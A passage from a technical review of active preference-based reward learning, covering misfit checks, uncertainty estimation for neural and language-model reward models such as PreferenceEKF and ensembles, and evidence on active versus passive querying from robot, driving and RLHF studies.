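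Twelve people took part in the user study, which used the coffee scene. Each person tried the old and edited priors, both with and without an explanation, in a balanced order. Each of these four combinations included two tasks of ten questions. The laptop distance was poorly taught in one task, and the distance to the person was poorly taught in the other. The study measured reward after the tenth question.

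| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the edited prior improve the learned reward? | yes, p < 0.001 |
| Did explanations improve it? | yes, p < 0.001 |
| Did the two together add more than the sum of their separate gains? | yes, p = 0.002 |
| Did explanations make questions easier to answer? | yes, p = 0.002 |
| Did they make the purpose of questions clearer? | yes, p = 0.026 |
| Did people feel the questions covered what mattered? | no significant difference, p = 0.113 |
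| Did people prefer any of the four combinations? | no significant difference, p = 0.231 |

The two parts helped about equally when used alone. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Some participants liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves or weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

The effects are large for a study of 12 people, but the study made the problem easier in two ways. The program was given the correct grouping of features, so the results don't include errors in diagnosis. Participants were also given the four objectives in advance and shown three good trajectories. The study therefore measured how well the program recovered an assigned goal, and people may be less clear about their own goals.

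The attention model can also introduce a new mismatch. Suppose a person with the weights (0.6, 0.8) is asked to focus on clearance in the query (4, −1), but weighs both features as usual. They pick the faster trajectory 83% of the time. Because the model leaves speed out of this query, the program counts those choices as evidence that the person dislikes clearance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the set of named features as learning progresses, but they have not yet tested this.

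### Whether active selection makes misfit worse

Passive collection uses the model only to interpret the answers. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active collection also uses it to choose the questions, so a wrong model damages both steps.

The motor noise shows one way this happens. Suppose noise rises steeply at high speeds, but in everyday movements a unit of speed adds only 0.2 units of noise. The best weight for speed in a model that omits noise is then 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.36, and random questions about everyday movements would lead to roughly this weight. Information gain favours large differences, so it selects extreme movements, in which a unit of speed adds a full unit of noise. The learned weight is then 0.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign for most of the arm's work. If the model had included noise, both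 sets of questions would have led to the same weights.

Tang and colleagues analyse this for regression in general. They split the squared prediction error into three parts: the error of the best predictor the model allows, the distance between that predictor and the learned one, and a term for how the two errors combine. This last term can be negative, in which case the errors partly cancel. Their bound on the total error grows with the mismatch between the training inputs and the inputs the model will be used on. They therefore choose inputs that are informative, typical of later use, and likely to make the errors cancel. In their experiments, this beat selecting by informativeness alone, and putting too much weight on informativeness could do worse than random selection.

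Those experiments did not involve people comparing trajectories, so the size of the effect here is uncertain. But the effect requires only a wrong model and an unusual set of questions, and preference learning often has both. This is another reason to draw pairs from the scenes where the robot will work and to choose perhaps one question in five at random.

### Checks during a session

**Repeated questions** measure consistency without relying on the reward model. The program repeats an earlier query after a delay and swaps the two options, so that people can't give the same answer by repeating the same click. If the person picks A with probability P each time, the two choices agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². For rewards that differ by 3, the model with β = 1 predicts 91% agreement. Agreement of 70% would imply that P is about 0.82 and β about 0.5. Ten repeats give a standard error of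 about 15 percentage points, so they reveal only large errors unless the program pools results from several people.

**Random audit questions**, the test questions mixed into the session to measure accuracy, can also reveal misfit. Suppose the program favours one option with an average probability of 0.9 over 30 random pairs. It should be right about 27 times, give or take 1.6. If it is right only 21 times, chance is a poor explanation. The two checks are most useful together:

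| Repeated answers | Audit predictions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | often wrong | missing feature, wrong functional form or steady inattention |
| inconsistent throughout | overconfident | β too high |
| consistent within a context but not between contexts | wrong in some contexts | changing preferences |

**Posterior predictive tests** look for a particular kind of misfit. For each sampled weight vector, the program simulates answers to the questions already asked and computes a statistic from them. If the real session's value lies far outside the simulated range, the model doesn't account for it. For a missing feature, the statistic could be how often the person picked the quieter option. For drift, it could be the difference in prediction errors between the first and second halves of the session. The test tends to miss mild misfit because the posterior was fitted to the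 same answers. Using audit answers kept out of the learning makes the test stricter.

Park and Collins also group their held-out pairs by how far apart the true rewards are, so that easy pairs don't hide errors on hard ones. With real people, the program can group by the predicted difference instead. Errors on close pairs are expected. Repeated errors on pairs with a large predicted difference are more serious, so it is worth replaying a few of those pairs for the person and asking what they saw.

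## Replacing the sampler when the reward model is large

The loop described so far needs a reward that is linear in a few features. When nobody can name the right features, the usual alternative is a neural network that computes a reward from the state at each time step and adds up the results over the trajectory. The network's parameters replace the weights w, and even a small network has thousands of them.

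### What fails and what carries over

A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. If the number of steps in a well-tuned random walk grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, Metropolis-Hastings needs about 1,000 times as many steps for this network as for five weights. Each step also takes longer because there is no fixed feature difference ψ to reuse, so the network must reprocess every state in both trajectories for each proposed set of parameters. With 50 states per trajectory, evaluating one answer takes about 540,000 multiplications instead of five. The whole walk therefore needs around 100 million times as much computation. A fast graphics processor might just manage that for this network, but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

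Even this estimate is optimistic, because the posterior is no longer log-concave. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the rewards. Every peak of the posterior has a copy for each ordering of the units, or about 10⁸⁹ copies for a layer of 64. The copies are harmless in themselves, but the posterior can also have peaks that correspond to different rewards, and a random walk can get stuck on one of them. The program also has to average the networks' rewards instead of their parameters, because averaging the parameters of two equivalent networks usually produces a network with different rewards.

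The rest of the loop stays almost the same. The response model uses R(A) − R(B) in place of w·ψ. Information gain needs only the probabilities Pᵢ that the sampled reward functions give to answer A, so any method that produces posterior samples will work. Scoring stays manageable if the program computes each trajectory's reward once per sample. For 1,000 trajectories and 100 samples, it computes 100,000 rewards, and each of the 499,500 pairs then needs only one subtraction per sample. The log-likelihood of held-out answers replaces the alignment metric, which is no longer usable because different parameters can express the same preferences.

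### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process avoids parameters by putting a probability distribution directly on the reward function. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, still describe each trajectory by hand-designed features but let the reward be any smooth function of them. The designer specifies how strongly the rewards at two points a and b in feature space vary together:

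k(a, b) = exp(−κ|a − b|²) − exp(−κ|a − c|² − κ|b − c|²).

The first term makes trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and κ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The other term sets the reward at a reference point c to zero. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so without this point the rewards could be determined only up to an additive constant.

The response model assumes normally distributed errors instead of the Gumbel errors behind the logistic curve, which gives P(A) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / √(2σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After each answer, the program approximates the posterior by a normal distribution. For any pair of trajectories, this provides an expected reward difference m and a variance g. The information gain then has an approximate formula that needs no samples:

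h(Φ(m / √(2σ² + g))) − √(s / (s + g)) · exp(−m² / (2(s + g))), where s = πσ² ln 2.

As before, the first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer and the other is the person's, and identical trajectories score zero. (The 2020 paper prints the person's term with only half the noise variance used in the program's term. With σ = 1 and m = 1.5, a pair whose reward difference the program already knows exactly would then score 0.24 bits instead of 0.)

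Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on a driving task with four features and a tossing task with two, using random linear and quadratic rewards and five repetitions. The Gaussian process could express quadratic rewards that a linear model could not, and it required fewer answers with actively chosen queries than with random ones. They selected test trajectories that were far apart in feature space, since most random movements are uneventful and would have dominated the score.

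The journal version by Bıyık and colleagues adds a variant that looks only for the best trajectory. In simulation, this variant came closest to the best trajectory when there were few answers. The original method took much more computation and could overtake it only after many queries.

Gaussian processes work well when there are only a few features. If each feature has unit variance, the average squared distance between two random trajectories is twice the number of features. With κ = ¼, the first term of k at that distance is 0.37 for two features and 0.00005 for 20. With 20 features, an answer about one pair therefore gives almost no information about other pairs, and the reward estimate remains uncertain nearly everywhere. A smaller κ lets each answer inform estimates for more distant trajectories, but it assumes a smoother reward. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated uncertainty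 will be too low.

The computation also grows with the cube of the number of answers. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) ran a Gaussian process on simulated comparisons between points of a mathematical test function. It processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours when the function had two inputs, but ran out of memory after 650 when the function had ten.

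### Sampling only the last layer

The final layer of a reward network is usually linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. If the program trains the whole network and then freezes every layer except the final one, the last hidden layer's outputs, summed over the trajectory, become the features φ(ξ). The posterior over the final layer's weights is log-concave again, and MCMC is practical for 64 weights. Bayesian REX (Brown et al., 2020) takes this approach.

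The program's uncertainty covers the weights but not the learned features. With few answers, many different hidden layers fit the data equally well, yet the program samples as if the ones it found were correct. Suppose the hidden layers of the robot arm's reward network don't encode motor noise because it hardly varied in the early queries. Every sample then gives equal reward to a loud and a quiet version of the same movement. The estimated information gain from comparing them is zero, so the program won't choose the query that would reveal the problem.

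### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

An ensemble is several networks trained on the same answers, each with different random starting parameters and a different data order. The program treats each network as a posterior sample. The networks tend to agree where the answers determine the reward, and may differ elsewhere. But their spread comes from the randomness of training rather than from Bayes' rule. Networks of the same design may all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the reward look more certain than it is.

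Ensembles are also small, because the program must train every member. With five members, the estimated variance of the predictions has a relative error of about 70% if the predictions are normally distributed, compared with 14% for 100 samples. A query can therefore rank highly just because the five networks' predictions happened to differ widely.

Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of hidden units on each pass, during both training and prediction, and treats each pass as a sample. A drawback is that the dropout rate largely determines the spread of the samples. Suppose a hidden unit adds 1 to a trajectory's reward and the dropout rate is 0.3. With the usual rescaling, the unit contributes 0 on 30% of passes and 1.43 on the rest, a standard deviation of 0.65. As long as training leaves the unit's contribution at 1, this spread does not shrink as more queries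 are answered.

The Laplace approximation finds a peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution there. The covariance is the inverse of

λI + Σ P(1 − P)ψψᵀ,

where the sum runs over the answers, λ is the precision of a normal prior, and ψ is the difference in last-layer features. The sum is the curvature of the logistic likelihood from earlier, with the sign reversed. For a whole network, the corresponding matrix has as many rows and columns as there are parameters, and Cercola and colleagues warn that it may not even describe a valid normal distribution. They apply the approximation only to the final layer of a language-model reward network. With about 512 parameters, the matrix has roughly 262,000 entries.

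A normal distribution fitted at one peak contains no information about other peaks. It is also symmetric, although an answer typically rules out weights on one side much more firmly than on the other. Omitting the factor P(1 − P), a common shortcut, adds to these errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, follows earlier work in omitting it so that the program can update the matrix without revisiting old answers. The factor never exceeds ¼, so without it every answer counts as at least four times as much evidence as it should, and an answer predicted with 95% confidence counts as about 21 times as much. Widening all the error bars can correct this on average, but confidently predicted answers will still count too much relative to the others.

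### PreferenceEKF, step by step

PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Bıyık's method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keeps a normal distribution over a few hundred directions in which the whole network can change. It updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm from navigation and robotics that tracks unknown quantities by replacing a curved response with its tangent. The default version works as follows:

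1. **Warm up.** Train the network on eight labelled pairs for 420 steps of gradient descent. Discard the first 20 sets of parameters and keep every other one after that, which leaves 200.
2. **Find the subspace.** Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the saved parameters varied most. Put 200 of these directions into a matrix A. Any point z in the subspace now gives a full network with parameters θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the last set from the warm-up.
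3. **Set the initial belief.** Give z a normal distribution with mean μ = 0 and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
4. **Choose a query.** Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and ask about the pair with the highest information gain.
5. **Update.** Adjust the mean and covariance of z using the new answer, then return to step 4.

The covariance matrix Σ has 40,000 entries, whereas one covering all 5,377 parameters would have about 29 million. Since 200 saved sets of parameters can span at most 200 directions, the decomposition discards nothing at the default setting. Random directions can be used instead and need no warm-up data. In a test on one task, they matched or beat the decomposition once the subspace was large enough.

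With y = 1 for A and y = 0 for B, the update is

H = P(1 − P) · (∇R(A) − ∇R(B))

S = HΣHᵀ + V

K = ΣHᵀ / S

μ ← μ + K(y − P)

Σ ← Σ − K S Kᵀ.

Here P is the predicted probability of A at the current mean, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. The row vector H measures how the prediction changes as z moves. V is the assumed noise variance of an answer, set to 0.07. K determines how far the mean moves for a given surprise, y − P. The program adds 0.0001 to each variance before an update so that it never stops learning. It repeats the linearisation five times per answer.

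In the two-feature example, the reward is linear, so z is just w and the gradient difference is ψ = (3, −3). At μ = 0, P is 0.5 and H is (0.75, −0.75). If the person picks A, one pass of the update moves the mean to (0.18, −0.18) and raises the predicted probability of A to 0.74. The variance along ψ falls from 0.07 to 0.033, while the variance at right angles to ψ stays at 0.07.

Exact Bayesian updating from the same starting point would move the probability at the mean only to 0.62 and leave about 80% of the variance, rather than 47%. The results differ because the filter fixes V at 0.07, while a yes-or-no answer with probability P has variance P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an evenly balanced question. A value of 0.07 is right only for answers that the model predicts with about 92% confidence, so the filter overreacts to answers on close questions. Zhou and Bıyık chose the noise settings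 by experiment and report that the method is sensitive to all of them. With a wide initial distribution and a small V, test performance rose for a few queries and then declined. With a narrow initial distribution and a large V, it barely improved.

### How well PreferenceEKF works

The main experiments use 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded movements that includes simulated walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight warm-up pairs, each run has 60 queries chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. Simulated people answer the queries, and roughly 5–15% of the answers are wrong. The paper compares five methods, each with active and random querying, over 12 random seeds. The ensemble has five networks, and the other methods draw 100 samples.

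Performance is the average height of the learning curve, measured by log-likelihood on 3,000 test pairs:

| Method | Gain from active over random queries | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over the active method |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
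| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beats the ensemble, Laplace and dropout, and most of its advantage must come from how it learns from answers rather than from which queries are chosen. Its active version is not significantly better than its random version, and judging by the averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. The paper suggests that PreferenceEKF overfits the warm-up data less. It also remained ahead when every method used five samples. With disagreement or predictive entropy as the acquisition function, active querying did not help PreferenceEKF or last-layer MCMC at all.

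An active run took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, about five times as long with the ensemble, 355 minutes with Laplace and 780 minutes with last-layer MCMC. PreferenceEKF processes only the newest answer, while the others retrain on all of them. When the researchers cut the baselines' training to match PreferenceEKF's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, but last-layer MCMC still worked.

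Last-layer MCMC learned about as well, so its 780-minute run time shouldn't rule it out. That is 13 minutes per query for a chain of about 520 iterations. If the program stores the hidden outputs, sampling 64 weights given 68 answers should take seconds, so most of the time probably comes from retraining the network and from the implementation.

PreferenceEKF was well calibrated, though the evidence is limited to one walking task with three seeds. It had the lowest calibration error and came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

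The researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards, with five seeds per task. All the active methods produced policies that behaved similarly, and these were as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The differences in log-likelihood therefore mattered little in practice on these tasks.

The camera-image experiments used three tasks from V-D4RL, the visual version of D4RL, with five seeds. A pretrained image network, tuned on 150 initial comparisons and then frozen, turned each image into 512 numbers. The filter tracked 500 random directions in the weight space of a small network that took these numbers as input. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout, but active querying beat random querying on some tasks and not others.

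Crowdsourced answers from real people were harder to predict. None of the five methods predicted them well, and active querying did not beat random querying for any of them. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to differences between annotators, since a normal distribution has only one peak and so suits one person at a time. They suggest particle filters, which can represent several peaks. These would help if the program were unsure which of two reward functions a single person has, but they would not be enough for a crowd. A crowd, like a person with changing moods, needs a response model with several reward functions. The ensemble can already represent several peaks, and it also predicted these answers poorly.

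Sampling within the subspace also cannot produce the right reward if that reward lies outside the chosen directions. The paper leaves open whether a few hundred directions would be enough for a reward model as large as a language model.

### Choosing pairs of responses for a language model

In a language-model reward model, a response replaces the trajectory and the prompt replaces the starting state. Both responses in a query answer the same prompt, for the same reason that Sadigh's two cars shared a scenario. The features are an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. A small network on top, called the head, computes the reward from the embedding. Keeping uncertainty only in the head makes updating practical after each batch of labels.

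Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) build such a loop in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write a response, giving 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model scores every response. The mean of the heads' scores is the estimated reward r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty u. The program gives each response a lower bound r − cu and an upper bound r + cu, where c is a constant. It then chooses one pair and obtains a label. After each batch of prompts, it retrains the heads on all the data. In the experiments, another language model provided the labels by scoring each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

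Suppose three responses have these estimates, with c = 1:

| Response | Reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Y | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Z | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The logistic model turns the bounds into a range for the probability that one response wins. For X against Y, the best case for X is a difference of 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79, and the worst case is 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9, which gives 0.29. A rule called InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range, which here is X and Y at 0.50, compared with 0.18 for Y and Z and 0.07 for X and Z.

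DeltaUCB, one of two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduce, picks the pair with the highest best-case probability, which here is Y and Z at 0.985. Their other rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws random rewards from the posterior and pairs the response that comes out best in one draw with the one that comes out worst in another. Both rules favor pairs with a large gap in quality, because such pairs have proved useful for fine-tuning language models. This is a different goal from learning the reward function. Even in the worst case, the model gives Y a 0.80 probability of beating Z, so the label will probably add little information. Both rules still use uncertainty, but as a reason to try responses that might be very good or very bad.

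Bounding each response's reward separately can also exaggerate the uncertainty about a pair. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 5 and 3, and another gives them −5 and −7. Each response has a standard deviation of about 7, so InfoMax rates the pair as extremely uncertain, even though both heads predict the same difference of 2. Information gain would be zero, because it compares the heads' predictions for the whole pair. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero.

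Cercola and colleagues use the Laplace approximation instead. They sample rewards from the posterior and select the response with the highest reward. They choose its rival by a weighted sum of two scores, one favouring strong responses and the other favouring those whose chance of winning is most uncertain. Equal weights worked best, but the test used a mathematical function with two inputs rather than language. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the language model along with the reward model as people's choices arrive, so the candidate responses change during learning. It models the uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, a general framework that also includes the ensemble of heads above.

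The best method for estimating uncertainty depends on the embedding. *RewardUQ* compares four methods on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters: ensembles of heads, ensembles of small adapters that modify every layer, dropout, and a Laplace approximation of a linear head. No method was best in every case. The two that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained to judge responses. With a general-purpose model, the two that also change the language model did better. This is the missing-feature problem again, since a head can only use what the embedding contains.

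That comparison used fixed sets of labels, so it does not show which method would choose the best queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that nobody has fully studied how good local approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network. It also describes an extension in which the program chooses the annotator as well as the pair, because some people's answers are more informative than others'.

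## How active querying compares with passive collection

An active loop needs a sampler, a search for the next pair and a person willing to wait. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions it saves compared with passive collection. Studies define passive collection differently, and the choice of baseline affects the answer.

### What counts as passive

The simplest baseline repeatedly draws a random pair from the pool and gets an answer. Wilson and colleagues used this baseline in 2012, as did most of the simulated robot experiments in earlier sections. Merker and colleagues also included random querying, although their main comparison was between priors.

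Another baseline is a fixed dataset, for which the designers draw all the pairs before sending them out for labelling. If both baselines draw at random from the same pool, their data are equally useful, because a random draw ignores earlier answers. The practical difference is that many people can label a fixed dataset at once.

A third baseline trains a policy on the answers so far, records its behaviour, and asks about random pairs of recordings. Although the pairs are random, the collection is not entirely passive, because earlier answers shaped the policy that produced the recordings. A study that compares active querying of a changing policy with a fixed dataset therefore measures the combined effect of newer behaviour and better selection.

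### Perfect answers in two dimensions

Active querying has its largest advantage when people never make mistakes. Suppose there are two features and only the direction of w is unknown, so the possibilities form a circle. Each answer rules out the half of the circle on one side of the line w·ψ = 0.

An active program can choose ψ so that this line cuts the remaining arc in half. After ten answers the arc measures 360°/1,024, or about 0.35°.

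Ten random lines cut the circle into 20 arcs with an average width of 18°. The remaining arc, which contains the true direction, tends to be wider than average because a wide arc is more likely to contain any given point. Treating opposite points as one leaves a circle of 180°, on which the ten cuts and the true direction are eleven random points with an average gap of 180°/11. The remaining arc consists of the two gaps on either side of the true direction, so its expected width is 360°/11, or about 33°.

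After n random questions, the expected remaining arc is 360°/(n + 1), so matching the ten active questions would take 1,023 random ones. Most of those would add no information. Once the arc has narrowed to 33°, for example, a random line cuts it only 18% of the time, and when the line misses, the earlier answers already determine the new one.

In practice, the number of features and the size of the pool both limit this advantage. With five features, the direction of w can vary in four independent ways, so ten perfect halvings narrow each of them by a factor of only about 2^(10/4), or 5.7. In two dimensions, the 45 pairs in APReL's car example would give at most 45 lines, which would divide the circle of directions into 90 arcs with an average width of 4°. An active program could find the right arc in about seven questions, but no pair in the pool could narrow it further, so asking all 45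 questions would lead to the same arc.

### Why noise shrinks the advantage

With noisy answers, a single question cannot rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Fisher information measures how much an answer can reveal, based on how strongly the answer's probability depends on w. For the logistic model it is

p(1 − p)ψψᵀ,

where p is the probability of A under the true weights. This is the same expression as the curvature of the log-likelihood in the section on updating the posterior. Information from separate answers adds up.

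The factor p(1 − p) never exceeds ¼, and the robot's abilities limit the length of ψ. One answer therefore adds at most |ψ|²/4 of information in any direction, and n answers add at most n times as much. The standard error of an estimate is roughly one over the square root of the information, so it can't fall faster than 1/√n however the program chooses its questions. Random questions also achieve 1/√n, so active selection can only improve the constant factor.

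The size of that constant can be worked out for the two-feature example. Let w have length 1 and let every ψ have length 4.24, like (3, −3). For the direction of w, the most informative ψ is at right angles to w, and it yields 18/4 = 4.5 units of information per answer. Averaged over all directions of ψ, a random question yields about 1.2 units. The standard errors are then:

| Answers | Best possible questions | Random questions |
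|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7° | 5.2° |
| 400 | 1.4° | 2.6° |
| 1,600 | 0.7° | 1.3° |

With noise, even 1,600 of the best possible questions leave more uncertainty than ten did without it. Random selection needs about 3.7 times as many answers for the same accuracy. The figures in the middle column are slightly better than a program could achieve, because it would have to know w to choose every ψ exactly perpendicular to it.

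The factor of 3.7 depends on how decisive the person is and how many features there are. The next table gives the number of random questions that match one ideal question, if ψ has a fixed length and random questions are equally likely to point in any direction:

| Largest possible w·ψ | Probability of picking the better option at that difference | Two features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|
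| 0.42 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 4.24 | 0.986 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 42.4 | almost 1 | 33 | 14 |

When answers are nearly random, all questions of a given length are about equally informative. Active selection then helps only by avoiding the direction along w, which gives no information about the trade-off between features. With many features, this helps very little. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which presents a method for choosing language-model training data, also predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets.

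Real pools are usually less even than this calculation assumes, which favours active selection. If only one random pair in 50 brings the robot arm close to a person, it takes about 500 random questions to get ten that reveal much about clearance. An active program can search for those pairs directly.

The calculation belongs to optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes active preference learning as a sequential version of optimal design. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same theory to language models, using a response's embedding as its features. Standard criteria include D-optimality, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance.

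Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, doubt that either criterion suits preference learning, because neither accounts for its structure. They propose two other selection rules. One has a problem-specific bound on the number of labels, which they show is optimal up to a constant. That constant depends on the largest possible reward difference, as do the results in the table above. The other is a simpler greedy method. Both used labels more efficiently than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data, but those methods were also active, so the comparison provides little evidence about how active querying compares with random selection.

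### A recent simulation with many questions

In simulations of assistive-robot users, Park and Collins measured how many questions it took to reach a 10% error rate on new comparisons. They interpolated between points on the average learning curves to get this number.

| Selection method | Questions needed | Saving factor over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | |
| Mutual information (information gain) | 563 | 1.7 |
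| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 2.3 |

These factors are close to those in the middle row of the previous table. Boundary Lookahead, Park and Collins's preferred method, produced more data near the preference boundary, where two outcomes have equal reward. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the best ψ is perpendicular to w, so both trajectories have the same reward. The method needed 545 fewer questions than random selection, which they convert to 18.2 fewer hours of experiments, at two minutes per question.

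They also report that noise amplified the gains in sample efficiency, which seems to contradict the previous section. Both can be true if the gain is measured by the number of questions saved instead of by a ratio. In the two-feature example with a largest reward difference of 4.24, reaching an error of 2.7° takes 100 ideal questions or about 370 random ones. With a largest difference of 0.42, it takes about 10,000 ideal questions or about 20,000 random ones. The ratio falls from 3.7 to 2, but the number of questions saved rises from about 270 to 10,000. Noise in their simulations may also have affected learning in ways that this simple model leaves out.

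### The driving experiments of 2017

The study by Sadigh and colleagues that started this line of work is often cited as evidence for active querying. In their simulation, one car learns how its owner wants it to drive while sharing the road with another car. Each query shows two driving trajectories of five time steps each in the same scenario. A simulated user who knows the true weights always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. The study measures success with the alignment metric, which starts at 0 because the uniform prior favours no direction.

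Sadigh and colleagues compared their full method with two reduced versions:

- The "non-active" version picks a scenario at random. It then draws two weight vectors from the current posterior, finds the best trajectory under each, and asks the user to compare the two.
- The "non-synthesis" version searches a sampled list of queries for the one that removes the most volume, instead of constructing a query by continuous optimisation.

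The full method's learning curve rose faster than either of the others. Paired t-tests gave t = 122 against the non-active version and t = 35 against the non-synthesis version, each with 1,999 degrees of freedom and p < 0.0001. After 200 questions, the posterior was concentrated near the true weights, which strongly favoured a heading along the road and slightly favoured keeping up speed.

These t-values overstate the evidence. They imply 2,000 paired measurements, which could be ten runs measured after each of 200 questions. A t-test assumes that the pairs are independent, and neighbouring points on the same learning curve are not. The values also do not show how many questions the full method saved.

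The "non-active" baseline uses the current posterior to create its trajectories, so it is not passive in the sense used here. It is essentially Thompson sampling in a random scenario. The researchers chose it because they considered completely random trajectories too weak a baseline, and it is a more sensible way to produce realistic driving. However, its two trajectories become harder to tell apart as the posterior narrows. The experiment therefore shows that volume removal with a chosen scenario beats Thompson sampling with a random one, but not how either compares with random pairs.

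A further simulation removed the driving and let the program choose ψ directly instead of finding trajectories that produce it. All versions did better. Active selection still helped, but continuous optimisation no longer beat searching a list. A list can cover a five-dimensional space of feature differences quite well, and searching it cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Constructing queries therefore helped in the first experiment because good pairs were hard to find among all possible movements of a car.

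In the same work's user study, each participant answered ten questions and then rated three trajectories on a 7-point scale: one from the learned weights, one from slightly altered weights and one from heavily altered weights. Participants preferred the one from the learned weights, so they could use the system to arrive at sensible driving. But because the study had no group with passive questions, it cannot show that active questions saved time.

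### An early warning from neural networks

In the same year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) described training simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short clips. The reward model was an ensemble of neural networks. The program drew many pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most.

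They removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one test, they chose queries at random instead of by disagreement. Random choice sometimes did better, and they acknowledged that their selection rule was crude and impaired performance on some tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* still describes disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based rule.

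The result was clearer in another test, where the program collected all its answers at the start of training instead of throughout and often learned badly. In the video game Pong, for example, a player trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained too little of the behaviour that the policy later produced. In these experiments, asking about the policy's current behaviour mattered more than choosing the questions whose answers were most uncertain.

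### Language models

The same distinction matters for the most striking claim about language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from a team at Google DeepMind, reports that its method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary training on 200,000. The team used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and about 200,000 training prompts. A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices, simulated the answers to the comparisons. The team measured success by how often this reward model preferred the new model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 unseen prompts.

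The study has four conditions:

| Method | Where the pairs come from | How the program picks a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | random |
| Periodic | a model retrained after every 400 batches of prompts | random |
| Online | the current model, updated after every batch | random pair out of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | the current model, updated after every batch | guided by uncertainty about the reward |

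The tenfold saving compares the last row with the first, so it reflects both an up-to-date model and better selection. It also reflects a change to the training rule, which adds a small positive amount to each reinforcement signal. Without this change, performance eventually collapsed as training continued over more batches. Only the last two rows show the effect of active selection, and their reward models also differ slightly because the information-directed version uses an ensemble. According to the paper, earlier active methods gave two- to fivefold gains. The paper also projects that its method would match a billion offline labels with one million, but this extrapolates fitted curves far beyond the data.

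Melikidze and colleagues kept the response pool fixed, which makes selection easier to isolate. They used each selection method's dataset in two ways. They trained a reward model on it, and they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks, with scores between 0 and 1:

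| Selection method | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small model against a large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Differences of at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model count as significant. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pair produced a worse fine-tuned model than random selection did. It produced a better reward model, but the difference fell just short of significance. Ordinary Thompson sampling was worse than random selection for both models. It tends to pair two good responses, and the difference between them gives the language model little to learn from.

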